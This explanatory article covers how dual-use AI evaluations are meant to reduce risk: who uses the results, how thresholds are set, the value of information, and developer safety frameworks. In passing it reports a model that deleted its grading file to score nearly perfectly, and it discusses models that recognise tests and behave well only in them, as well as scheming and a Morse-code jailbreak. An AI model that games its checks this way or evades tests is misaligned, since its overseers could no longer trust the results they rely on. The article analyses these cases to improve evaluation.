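# Theory of change for dual-use AI evaluations: who uses the results and how they are meant to reduce risk

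## What dual-use evaluations are and what a theory of change adds

A dual-use AI evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, through abilities that also have legitimate uses. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and so do outside testers, usually called third-party evaluators, which include government institutes, nonprofits and university groups. A test reduces risk only if someone learns the result and acts differently because of it. A theory of change states who would act, what they would do, and why that would reduce the risk.

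### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that serves legitimate work and could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, a model that can work out why a virology experiment failed and suggest a fix saves time for a laboratory developing a vaccine, but it could also save time for someone trying to grow a pathogen as a weapon. In computer security, a company that wants to repair its software and an intruder who wants to break into it both have to find the flaws first, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to both.

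The term is loosely defined. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, tied it to high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological or chemical weapon, and automating the search for software flaws to attack. The order did not specify how much risk counts as serious. In 2024 interviews about how developers should report such capabilities to the US government, many experts independently complained that the definitions were too vague. A company unsure of what counts may report too much, to protect itself from liability, and overwhelm the officials who read the reports. Or it may report too little, because it fears that some reports would fall outside the law's protections.

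### The main forms of evaluation

"Evaluation" covers the whole process of testing a model and reporting the result, including the tasks, conditions, scoring and interpretation. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model can produce from tests of what people can do with it. A test of the first kind might check whether a model correctly answers a question about a pathogen. It is harder to find out whether the answer would help a malicious person who already has a search engine, and doing so usually requires human participants.

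A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. Two well-known examples, GPQA and WMDP, cover chemistry and biology among other subjects. Because the questions stay the same, evaluators can use them to compare models. The questions also become less useful over time, because developers can train models to do well on them, and a model that had the questions in its training data will score higher than its ability warrants.

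In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal that takes many steps, and the evaluators check whether it reached the goal. Stanford's Cybench consists of professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. According to a newsletter article, Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, so the benchmark can't measure any capability beyond that level.

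Uplift is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task with a model, compared with the tools they already have. An uplift study measures it by having participants attempt a task with and without the model. The model may help people produce the same plan faster or with less skill, or produce a more dangerous one. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect a plan's success than access to a language model. Differences that large between participants make a modest uplift hard to detect.

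In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to get around a model's protections or provoke behaviour that its developer does not want. Red-teaming is good at finding weaknesses that nobody had thought of. People use the word for many different exercises, so two red-teaming reports on the same model may have little in common.

A safeguard test measures how well a safeguard works, such as how many harmful requests it stops or how much skill it takes to get past. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as refusal training, a filter, or limits on who has access. Evaluators who measure capability often want to test the model without its safeguards. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes evaluators who work on versions without safety training, or who train a model further to bring out its dangerous abilities.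 Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, and a test with weak elicitation understates what the model can do.

### Where the idea of a theory of change comes from

A theory of change is an explicit account of how an activity should change an outcome through the people it reaches and what they do. The idea took shape in the evaluation of social programmes, where "evaluation" means a study of whether the programme works. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), the American evaluation scholar Carol Weiss discussed foundation-funded efforts to improve life in poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies of such efforts had counted outcomes like school attendance and unemployment but had seldom examined the assumptions behind the efforts. Weiss proposed that evaluators write those assumptions down in fine detail and collect data on each to see which ones fail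 and where.

Weiss's example is a job-training programme for disadvantaged young people. She breaks the path from training to work into more than a dozen steps. The young people have to hear about the course, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to teach skills that match the market. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. She thought the benefits of job training are usually so small, at best a 5 to 10 percent higher employment rate among participants, because so many of these steps can fail. Policy circles called one San Diego scheme a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group had work. Some of that difference had faded by the fifth year.

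Michael Quinn Patton, another American evaluator, applied the same doubt to evaluations themselves. In the 1970s he and a group of students followed up 20 evaluations of federal health programmes. Patton recalls in *Intended Uses of Findings* (2008) that none of the people they interviewed had carefully considered beforehand how they would use the findings. He came to judge an evaluation above all by "intended use by intended users", where an intended user is the named person or body whose decision the result should inform. His *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist* (2002) includes a rehearsal before anyone collects data. The evaluator makes up plausible findings, the intended users work out what they would do with them, and then everyone decides whether the study is worth its cost.

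Weiss looked for the step where a programme fails, and Patton looked for the people who would act on a study. Dual-use evaluation needs both approaches because the evaluation is itself the programme, which people fund in the hope that it will lower a risk.

### Five links, and how each can fail

For dual-use evaluations, the chain has five links: a valid result, a user who receives it, a decision it is relevant to, an action, and lower risk.

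A dual-use evaluation reduces risk through a series of steps, and a failure at any one of them is enough to prevent this. Suppose a developer tests a new model and correctly finds that it gives novices substantial uplift in producing a pathogen. The executive in charge of the launch gets the report in time. The result crosses a capability threshold in the company's safety framework, a published policy that links such thresholds (levels of ability at which the company has said it will act) to safeguards, security or limits on release. The company adds a filter for dangerous biology requests, and someone who would have relied on the model fails to produce the pathogen.

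Even a careful team can miss a serious ability because it lacks the skill to draw it out. Evaluators can probably draw out more of a model's abilities than amateurs, who lack money and expertise, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that they might not match a nation-state. The launch executive could then read the report on time, follow the company's rule, and still release a model that a state's weapons programme can use.

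A sound result can also fail to reach the people who could act on it. For example, a university group might find that an openly available biological design tool markedly improves pathogen design. A health agency could start on countermeasures if it knew, but the group has no contact there and the agency has nobody assigned to take such reports, so the group presents the finding at an academic conference. A 2024 US proposal aimed to close this gap by creating a central office to collect reports of dual-use capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond.

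A result can also reach the right people without bearing on any decision they have to make. *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, an online post about AI benchmarks, contains the complaint that such benchmarks do not convince policymakers, so there is "no if-then action plan". The same post quotes a reply from Jim Babcock, who points out that experts use evaluations to stay aware of the situation themselves. That is a fair answer only if those experts have a decision to make. Timing also matters, since even a thorough report cannot inform a launch decision if it arrives a week after launch. The usual remedy is to set a decision rule before testing that states which result leads to which action.

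A user can also get a relevant, timely, correct result and do nothing. In the early 1970s Patton worked on a survey of teachers in Kalamazoo, Michigan, that found very low morale and allegations of administrative abuse. The superintendent of schools called the results "absurd" and attacked Patton as a hired gun. But the school board read the full report, including pages of quotations, and required major changes in the administration. If the superintendent had been the only reader with the power to act, the study would have changed nothing. A third-party evaluator who warns a developer shortly before a launch may have no one else with that power to turn to.

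Finally, the action may not reduce the risk. Suppose a developer learns that its model would help a state attacker and, as its policy requires, withholds the model from the public. The attacker might still steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. In 2024 experts believed that determined state actors could already steal the weights of leading models. Evaluators call a documented action by a company or government in response to a finding "uptake". Uptake is good evidence that somebody acted, but it is much harder to show with data whether the risk fell.

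### Threat models and validity

A theory of change differs from a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists what a test of dangerous capabilities should measure. The list resembles a threat model: the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the AI model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. A team could fill in every item without knowing who will read its report. A theory of change connects the test to the people who could use its results to prevent the harm.

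A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. For dual-use evaluations that is always somewhat in doubt, because evaluators can't test a model in a real biological attack and instead measure proxies, such as correct answers or shorter planning times. Even a benchmark that is a valid measure of biological knowledge doesn't establish how much risk a model poses. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that scores on biological benchmarks have improved markedly while their meaning for actual risk to society remains unclear. It argues that someone has to convert the scores into risk assessments before they can inform high-stakes policy.

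*The limits of black box evaluations* argues that what a result means for safety depends on theoretical assumptions that people usually leave unstated, so those who disagree on theory are liable to disagree about the result too. A developer's executive and a worried official might draw opposite conclusions from the same uplift figure, and better measurement won't settle their disagreement. Patton's rehearsal with made-up findings would at least expose it while there is still time to choose a test that both would accept.

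### Kinds of use

A theory of change should specify which meaning of "use" it relies on, because the word has more than one. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven ways of thinking about how policymakers use research. Later scholars mostly work with a simpler division into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces this division to Weiss and to later scholars who expanded her typology, notably Pelz, while Patton credits a 1981 article by Leviton and Hughes.

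Instrumental use means a finding directly informs a decision. For example, a school board stops paying for D.A.R.E., a drug-education course taught by police officers, after a study shows no effect on pupils' drug use. A developer uses an evaluation in the same way when it delays a release because a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Conceptual use changes how people think about a subject without leading to a particular decision. Some evaluators openly aim for this. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about building tests for policymakers, describes running many benchmarks on many models to give officials an overview of the field.

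Symbolic use means citing research to support a position one already holds, or to appear to consult evidence. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht accuses the leading AI companies of something similar. Leicht argues that they have used somewhat frightening capability results to their own advantage, and that the more such results look like part of a publicity system, the less they will be trusted as policy instruments. Symbolic use is not always improper. Patton cites Weiss and two colleagues, who saw nothing wrong with using evaluation evidence to strengthen an existing case. It becomes a problem for a theory of change when the results were supposed to inform a decision that the company had already made.

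Weiss and her colleagues later added imposed use, in which a higher authority requires others to act on evaluations. For example, some American school districts felt forced to drop D.A.R.E. despite local support, because it was not on the federal list of approved programmes. The AI counterpart is a release condition, a requirement set by law or official practice that a model be tested or meet a standard before or after release.

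Experience with social programmes should lower expectations of dramatic instrumental use. In Patton's follow-up of the federal health evaluations, 78 percent of the decision makers who responded said the study had had an impact on the programme, yet none of the evaluations led directly and immediately to a major decision. They mostly reduced uncertainty or sped up changes already under way. Shea's 1991 study of 332 Canadian programme evaluations found that 55 percent reported instrumental use and 65 percent conceptual use. Evaluators who had identified specific decision makers to take responsibility for using the findings reported significantly more instrumental use. These percentages are probably too high, because people were reporting on their own work. One important difference is that AI developers with published thresholds, unlike the health officials, have said in advance what they will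 do.

### Apollo Research's account

Apollo Research audits advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. It set out its theory of change early and in detail in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, which divides the benefits of evaluations into direct and indirect effects. The paper also covers audits of security, training plans, deployment and governance.

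Evaluations reduce risk directly by identifying dangerous systems, which makes people less likely to deploy them or connect them to tools they could use to do damage. Apollo adds that audits can be worthwhile without catching every flaw, since finding some already lowers the risk.

Evaluations can also reduce risk indirectly by helping safety research. Without good tests, a company may deploy a misaligned system without knowing it and learn of the problem from an accident, so its first attempt at making the system safe has to succeed. If tests reliably catch unsafe systems during training or before deployment, researchers get many attempts and can see which techniques work. Apollo calls this turning a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. The argument is mainly about misalignment, but it partly applies to misuse, because developers can test a safeguard and fix its flaws before an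 attacker finds them.

The other main indirect effect is on governance. For example, demonstrating that a system has superhuman hacking ability could persuade developers, policymakers and the public that the danger is real, and lead them to propose mandatory safety measures or slower development. In Weiss's terms, this is conceptual use meant to lead to instrumental use. It is the hardest of Apollo's effects to check because the intended audience is broad and has no particular decision pending.

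Apollo Research acknowledges several limits of audits. They can create false confidence, either through honest error or because a company uses them to appear safer than it is. Companies may do less safety work of their own once they can point to an auditor. Behavioural tests can at best prove that a dangerous capability is present, not that it is absent. Once a test has consequences, developers have a reason to train their models to pass it, though auditors can partly counter this by keeping some tests secret. Auditors who depend on a few large customers have a reason to please them, as financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis, so Apollo proposes that regulators choose the auditors.

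Apollo says auditors can only make recommendations, which companies are free to ignore. It concedes that "there is not much point in doing audits" if those recommendations lead to no interventions that improve safety. It also assumes that regulations will eventually require independent audits and that they will require specific actions after worrying results. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* calls both assumptions clearly wrong.

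## Naming the user, the decision and the action

An evaluator who can't rely on regulators to force a response has to find someone who will respond anyway, preferably before building the test. Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company that designs tests of dangerous capabilities, set out a procedure for this in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025). The procedure begins with the decision the results will inform and ends with a capability threshold. Their examples come from cybersecurity.

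### From a decision to a threshold

In the running example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow an AI system to be deployed. The worry is that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

The evaluator starts by asking how the decision maker will reach the decision. The results might be the only basis for it or one input among several. Experts might study them, or an automatic system might turn them directly into a decision. Gekker and colleagues assume that experts will study the results and then decide, and that the decision maker cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in one state. Specifying this early saves work later, because if the state has no nuclear plants, nobody has to test whether a model can help attack one.

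The second step is to choose a threat model and narrow it to a risk scenario, a concrete version of the threat with a particular kind of target and a time frame. In one of the paper's scenarios, a security expert uses an AI system to write malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and attacks a reactor out of personal resentment. The running example has a more ordinary attacker, a software developer who works for an infrastructure operator and attacks it from inside.

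Next the evaluator works out which capabilities would make a critical difference to that attacker. Good candidates are bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the job, and anything that would let the attacker work on a much larger scale. Insiders can already program, and they know the system and don't need to scout it from outside, so there is little point in testing those skills. They probably lack the skill of lateral movement, which means getting from the one machine they control to more important machines on the same network. Gekker and colleagues choose this capability, combined with the ability to keep running malicious code along the way.

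The last step is to set the threshold, which an evaluator can derive from a level of risk the decision maker finds unacceptable or from what attackers can already do without the model. Code that basic security products catch at once would do little harm in a monitored network. The working threshold is therefore that the model writes code that gets past these products, moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts. The evaluator can run the attempts against security products that meet the state's own standard for infrastructure.

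The 10% is only an assumption, and the right figure depends on the scenario. An insider who can retry quietly will eventually succeed whether the chance of success per attempt is 10% or 2%, while one whose first failure sets off an alarm probably gets a single attempt.

A team that started from an existing test could easily have measured a different skill. Several evaluations have used challenges from CSAW, a long-running hacking competition, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these are general computer-science problems, such as finding a way through a maze. The scenario also affects scoring. Zhang and colleagues scored models on hacking tasks by whether they finished the whole task alone and by how many sub-tasks they completed. The whole-task score fits a scenario in which an AI system acts on its own, while the sub-task score fits the insider scenario, because the insider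 can do the remaining parts himself.

### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for a threshold. It must be reasonably convenient to measure. It must correspond strongly to the threat model, so that there is reason to think an AI model above the threshold makes the harm more likely. And it must be reasonably easy to resolve, meaning experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it.

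They consider the last requirement crucial because a dispute while a test is being designed does much less damage than a dispute over its results. They prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds for the same reason. Experts can usually agree on whether a piece of code got past a named security product, but they are much less likely to agree on whether the yearly probability of a blackout has passed 1%.

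These requirements conflict. A multiple-choice score is easy to measure and resolve but may have little to do with a real attack, while a threshold written in terms of real attacks tends to be vague. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to tell when a model has definitely reached one. Developers work around this by adding a safety buffer. They choose a test result that indicates the model is still some months, or some amount of training compute, short of the real threshold.

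If a test's threshold is too lenient and the test misses a critical capability, the decision maker may allow something dangerous. If the threshold is too strict, the test holds back useful models for no reason, and people may no longer trust it by the time a real risk appears.

The procedure ends once the threshold is set, so the experts in the example would know which capability counts as dangerous but would not yet have agreed on what to do about a model that has it.

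### What a report should state

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) add the missing action in *Evaluation Cards*. They extracted 730 recommendations and other points from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice, and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. They used both to build a framework for what an AI evaluation report should contain.

A report should give the evaluation's purpose, what would count as success, and where and when people will use the results, for example inside a company before a release. It should name the audience, the decisions they should use the results for, and the uses to avoid. Most importantly for a theory of change, it should state which concrete decisions depend on the results and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as holding back a release, adding a safeguard or increasing monitoring. Reuel and colleagues also want evaluators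 to commit to thresholds and decision rules before the run and to record any later departure from them.

Few evaluators report this much. When Reuel and colleagues applied their scheme to 635 public benchmarks, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. None linked to a preregistered plan, though some evaluators may have had plans that they never published. Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, so the figures are better evidence of general reporting habits than of practice in dual-use testing.

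Official guidance goes part of the way towards naming the user, the decision and the action. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators by a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells them to specify the purpose of an evaluation before they develop or run a test. Its examples are comparing the capabilities of different models and assessing a model's cyber misuse risk. Neither purpose identifies who will act on the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency, also puts objectives first. It mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as readers of evaluation reports. These people mostly decide whether to buy or install an AI system,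 and few of them could do much about a model that helps attack a power grid.

### Rewriting "inform policymakers"

Many evaluation projects give "inform policymakers" as their aim. Here is what a full statement might look like, for an invented project that continues the insider example:

"By 1 March 2027, the head of cybersecurity at the energy ministry must decide whether next year's security standard will require grid operators to limit how far one employee's account can reach. If developers with no security training, using any publicly available model, get from their own workstation to a control server undetected in at least 10% of attempts, she will include the requirement. Otherwise, she will leave the standard unchanged and ask for a new test in the autumn."

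The evaluator can now check each part while the project is still easy to change. By calling the official, the evaluator might learn that a committee writes the standard and meets in January, which would mean the plan names the wrong user and the wrong date. Or the official might say that she intends to include the requirement whatever the test finds. In that case the test won't affect her decision, and the evaluator should look for a different decision to inform.

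The sentence about what happens after a low result is as important as the one before it, because without it readers can't tell whether the two results would lead to different actions. Writing both sentences is a short version of Patton's rehearsal with made-up findings.

An official's statement of when she would act doesn't have to be public or binding to be useful. If an evaluator knows that she expects to act at about 10%, the evaluator can make sure the test distinguishes 5% from 15%, and needn't spend money distinguishing 60% from 70%. The official may prefer not to commit herself publicly, because she could later learn something that changes her mind, and a published rule would make the change look like weakness.

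### What positive and negative results can support

Apollo Research acknowledges that tests can prove that a dangerous capability is present but not that it is absent. One reason is that a model may fail a task only because the testers did not elicit the capability well.

A cybersecurity case shows how much elicitation can matter. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime then put the same model in a different scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A decision maker who stopped models scoring above 10% would have cleared this one on the first result but stopped it on the later ones.

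Evaluators also need to check how a model got a positive result. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that passed a hacking challenge by writing out a command and its correct output without running the command. It had evidently seen the challenge in training. Another model was scored on whether its output matched a certain file. It deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score. Evaluators can usually investigate such problems by reading the record of the run, whereas the record of a failed run cannot rule out that a better method would have succeeded. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the test task, and evaluators need the threat model to connect that task to real harm.

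A "no danger found" claim therefore depends on assumptions. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of what it calls an inability argument, which claims that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even with all restrictions removed. The argument needs all of the following:

- The testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm with the system.
- A system that fails the test tasks could not carry out any of those attacks.
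- The system fails the tasks even after the testers have trained it to do them, and such training reliably brings out what the system can do.
- The system stays incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or its developer modifies it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, arrive at much the same assumptions. They stress that success at the test task has to be necessary for the dangerous one, since an attacker with another route could still succeed even if the model fails the test. In the insider example, a model that is bad at lateral movement could still help a developer who already administers a critical server, because he doesn't need lateral movement to reach it.

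They think these assumptions may be defensible for human misuse, especially if evaluators can work with a model that has no safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They see no way at present to justify assuming full elicitation for AI systems that might act on their own. They propose that regulators should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development where the justification is inadequate. They acknowledge that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so in practice the proposal might stop any developer whose safety argument rests on test results alone. Someone who rejects the halt could still think that users of the results deserve to see the assumptions. For example, a minister who reads "no danger found" should know how long the testers spent on the model.

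More testing doesn't remove the problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives a simple example. A tester starts out thinking a system is equally likely to be misaligned or safe, and assumes that a misaligned one would misbehave on 1% of inputs, independently each time. About a thousand tests without misbehaviour then bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well in them would pass all thousand whether or not it was safe, so the odds would stay even.

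Misuse tests can fail in a similar way even when the model isn't scheming. If a thousand attempts share one weakness, they are closer to one attempt than to a thousand independent ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release, and a thousand test requests in plain English would not have revealed it.

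Safety engineers in other fields seldom rest a claim of safety on tests alone. They combine tests with other evidence, including formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and gave no reason why they were enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks a case inherited from Google DeepMind to rely on control mechanisms and other safeguards, and finds that many objections that would defeat a pure inability argument then matter less. A user who doubts a negative result can likewise keep the safeguard in place.

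### What a test is worth to its user

If the user will keep the safeguard whatever the test finds, though, the test has done nothing for that decision. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. For a dual-use test, the decision value is the expected loss of the best action without the result, minus the expected loss when the user chooses the best action after each result. In symbols, with a for the action, r for the result and L for the loss:

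Decision value = minₐ E[L(a)] − Σᵣ P(r) · minₐ E[L(a) | r]

In an invented example, a dangerous model does 200 units of harm if it is left unprotected. Protecting a model prevents this harm but has drawbacks equivalent to 10 units of harm. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and falsely flags 20% of harmless ones. Before the test, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous (the prior).

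Without the test, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20, which is 10% of 200. Protection costs only 10, so the user protects.

Now suppose the user tests 100 such models. Of the 10 dangerous ones, 9 test positive, and so do 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A model that tests positive therefore has a one in three chance of being dangerous. The expected loss from doing nothing would be 66.7 units, so the user protects. Of the 73 models that test negative, only one is dangerous. The expected loss from doing nothing is then about 2.7 units, so the user skips protection. Averaged over all 100 models, the expected loss is 2.7 units from protecting 27% of the time, plus 2 units from the one dangerous model that tests negative, for a total of 4.7. The test lowers the expected loss from 10 units to 4.7, so it is worth 5.3 units.

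If the prior is 50%, the user again protects without the test, at a cost of 10. A positive result raises the chance of danger to 82%, and a negative result lowers it to 11%. Even at 11%, the expected loss without protection is 22 units (11% of 200), more than the cost of protection. The user protects either way, so the test is worth 0.

The test's value depends just as much on the cost of protection. With the 10% prior and a protection cost of 50, a user without the test does nothing and expects to lose 20. After a positive result, the user chooses protection, because 50 is less than the expected loss of 66.7 without it. The expected loss with the test is 27% of 50, plus 2 for the missed model, or 15.5, so the test is worth 4.5. If protection costs 100, even a positive result doesn't justify it, and the test is worth 0 again.

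| Prior | Cost of protection | Without the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Protect | Protect | Do nothing | 5.3 |
| 50% | 10 | Protect | Protect | Protect | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | Do nothing | Protect | Do nothing | 4.5 |
| 10% | 100 | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |

A user should protect when the chance of danger is higher than the cost of protection divided by the harm. For the three costs in the example, the cut-offs are 5%, 25% and 50%. At a 10% prior, the test moves the user's estimate either up to 33% or down to 1.4%, so it is useful only to someone whose cut-off lies between those two figures. It is worth most, 12.6 units, to a user whose protection costs 20 units and who would be indifferent between protecting and doing nothing without it.

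A test can have a high decision value without lowering the risk. In the first row of the table, the user would have protected every model without the test, so there would have been no harm. With the test, she saves a lot of money on protection but accepts 2 units of expected harm. In the third row, the test is worth slightly less to the user, but it reduces expected harm from 20 to 2. Someone who funds evaluations to prevent harm should look for users like the one in the third row, who wouldn't act unless a test gave them a reason to. The first user also relies entirely on the negative result, which is the weaker kind of evidence.

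Suppose that, because of poor elicitation, the test catches only half of dangerous models, but the first user still believes it catches 90%. She keeps skipping protection after negative results, and her expected loss rises to 12.3 units, more than the 10 she would have lost with no test. If she knew the true figure, she would ignore the test and protect every model. So the report should state the assumptions behind a negative result for the user's own sake.

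A more accurate test can change a decision that a less accurate one can't. At the 50% prior, a perfect test would be worth 5 units. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026), which applies the same theory to company trials of AI tools, treats the value of perfect information only as an upper bound and considers what a company can learn from the specific trial. In the 50% example, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models, instead of 90%, before a negative result could lead the user to skip protection.

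Estimates of the harm from an AI-assisted pandemic can differ by a factor of a thousand, and so can estimates of its probability, so a figure like 5.3 is meaningless for a real test. The comparison behind it still works with rough inputs, because the evaluator only needs to know whether some plausible result would move the user across the cut-off. If no plausible result would do that under any reasonable guess, this decision can't justify the test.

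### Hard cases

Some evaluations have no named user, so the formula has no decision to apply to. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* lists several benefits that don't require one: tests can advance the basic science of AI, give society early warning of things like job losses, and provide shared reference points for debates about regulation. These benefits are real, and mostly what Weiss would call conceptual use. An evaluator can still estimate the chance that someone will act on the result. If there is a 5% chance that some official facing the same decision as the first user will pick it up, the expected value from that source is about 0.27 units. The rule in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* seems fair here: if a trial is worth less to the decision than it costs, its sponsors shouldn't run it unless they state some independent reason. Wanting to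 learn how to measure something is a good reason if it is the real one. Funders' wider criteria are a separate matter.

Other evaluations have several users with different standards of proof. If the users in the example whose protection costs 10, 50 and 100 all read the same positive result, the first two should act and the third should not. If the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail", its cut-off will not suit all of them. It is better to publish the score and the error rates and let each user set a cut-off in advance.

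But not every user can work with raw scores. Gekker and colleagues want the intended user of a set of tests to be able to understand its scoring, even if that user knows little about the subject, and they admit that it is hard to combine many tests into one clear score. Reuel and colleagues show the same record in two ways. Researchers see the settings and the missing details, while officials see a plain-language note on what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

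Different users sometimes need different tests. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes that evaluations for developing a model favour speed and diagnostic detail, those for choosing between models favour standardisation, and those for deployment favour caution. A team that tries to satisfy everyone may end up with a test that is too slow for engineers and not cautious enough for regulators. It should probably design for the user whose action would prevent the most harm and treat other uses as secondary.

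Some users cannot act on the results they receive. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation has value only through the repairs that depend on it. The firm it studied received findings every fortnight but changed its live system only three times. After one change in April, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. The firm seems to have lacked the capacity to fix problems more than it lacked information, so weekly testing would have helped it little. However, a policy of bundling many fixes into a few releases would have produced the same pattern.

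An official with no legal power over a model's release cannot act on a test result herself, so the test is of no use to her unless she uses it to ask the legislature for new powers. The legislators are then the users, and the test has to persuade them before they vote. An evaluator could also look for someone who can act, as happened when the Kalamazoo teachers' survey reached the school board. Preparing the action in advance may also help, because a developer that has already built and tested a filter can switch it on the day after a bad result.

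Some users can act on a result but have no incentive to. Suppose that a company would bear only 20 of the 200 units of harm. After a positive result, it expects to lose 6.7 units if it does nothing, which is less than the 10 that protection costs. Doing nothing is therefore rational for the company, even though others would bear the remaining 180 units if the harm occurred. A more accurate test could help if it made positive results much more convincing, but liability or a legal requirement would address the cause more directly.

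Finally, some readers should not see the result. A report that a certain model can guide a novice past a particular step in growing a pathogen is useful to a health agency, but it also tells the novice which model to use and what to ask it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recognises that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities are sensitive too. Barnett and Thiergart would publish a developer's assumptions only where this doesn't alert attackers to new threats. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to explain how they weighed openness against the risk of misuse, and to say who received the results at each stage.

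Evaluators usually give the full report to the decision maker and a shorter one to the public. The public version can state the purpose, threshold and outcome without the prompts or task details. Even the outcome alone may help an attacker choose which model to use, so the evaluator might withhold it until the safeguards are in place.

Secrecy makes negative results much harder to trust. A few cleared experts are enough to confirm that a model did a task, but a negative result depends on whether someone else could have thought of a better attack, and secrecy leaves fewer people to look for one. Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review a developer's stated assumptions, which could restore some of the lost scrutiny.

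## AI developers as the user: release decisions and safeguard testing

An AI developer can act on a test result more easily than anyone else. It decides when to release a model and who gets access, it can add a filter within weeks, and its staff can read details too dangerous to publish. Developers use dual-use evaluations to decide whether a model needs safeguards and to test whether those safeguards work.

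*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that a company usually starts by assessing whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the company applies safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A capability test therefore leads to a decision that someone senior has to make, while a safeguard test mostly finds faults that engineers fix before testing again.

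### Deciding whether a model needs protection

The process starts from thresholds. Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

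OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called High and Critical. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction.

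Testers look for evidence of these abilities and pass their findings to people who can delay a release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Specialists assess the risk and draft the report, then colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development and release can go ahead.

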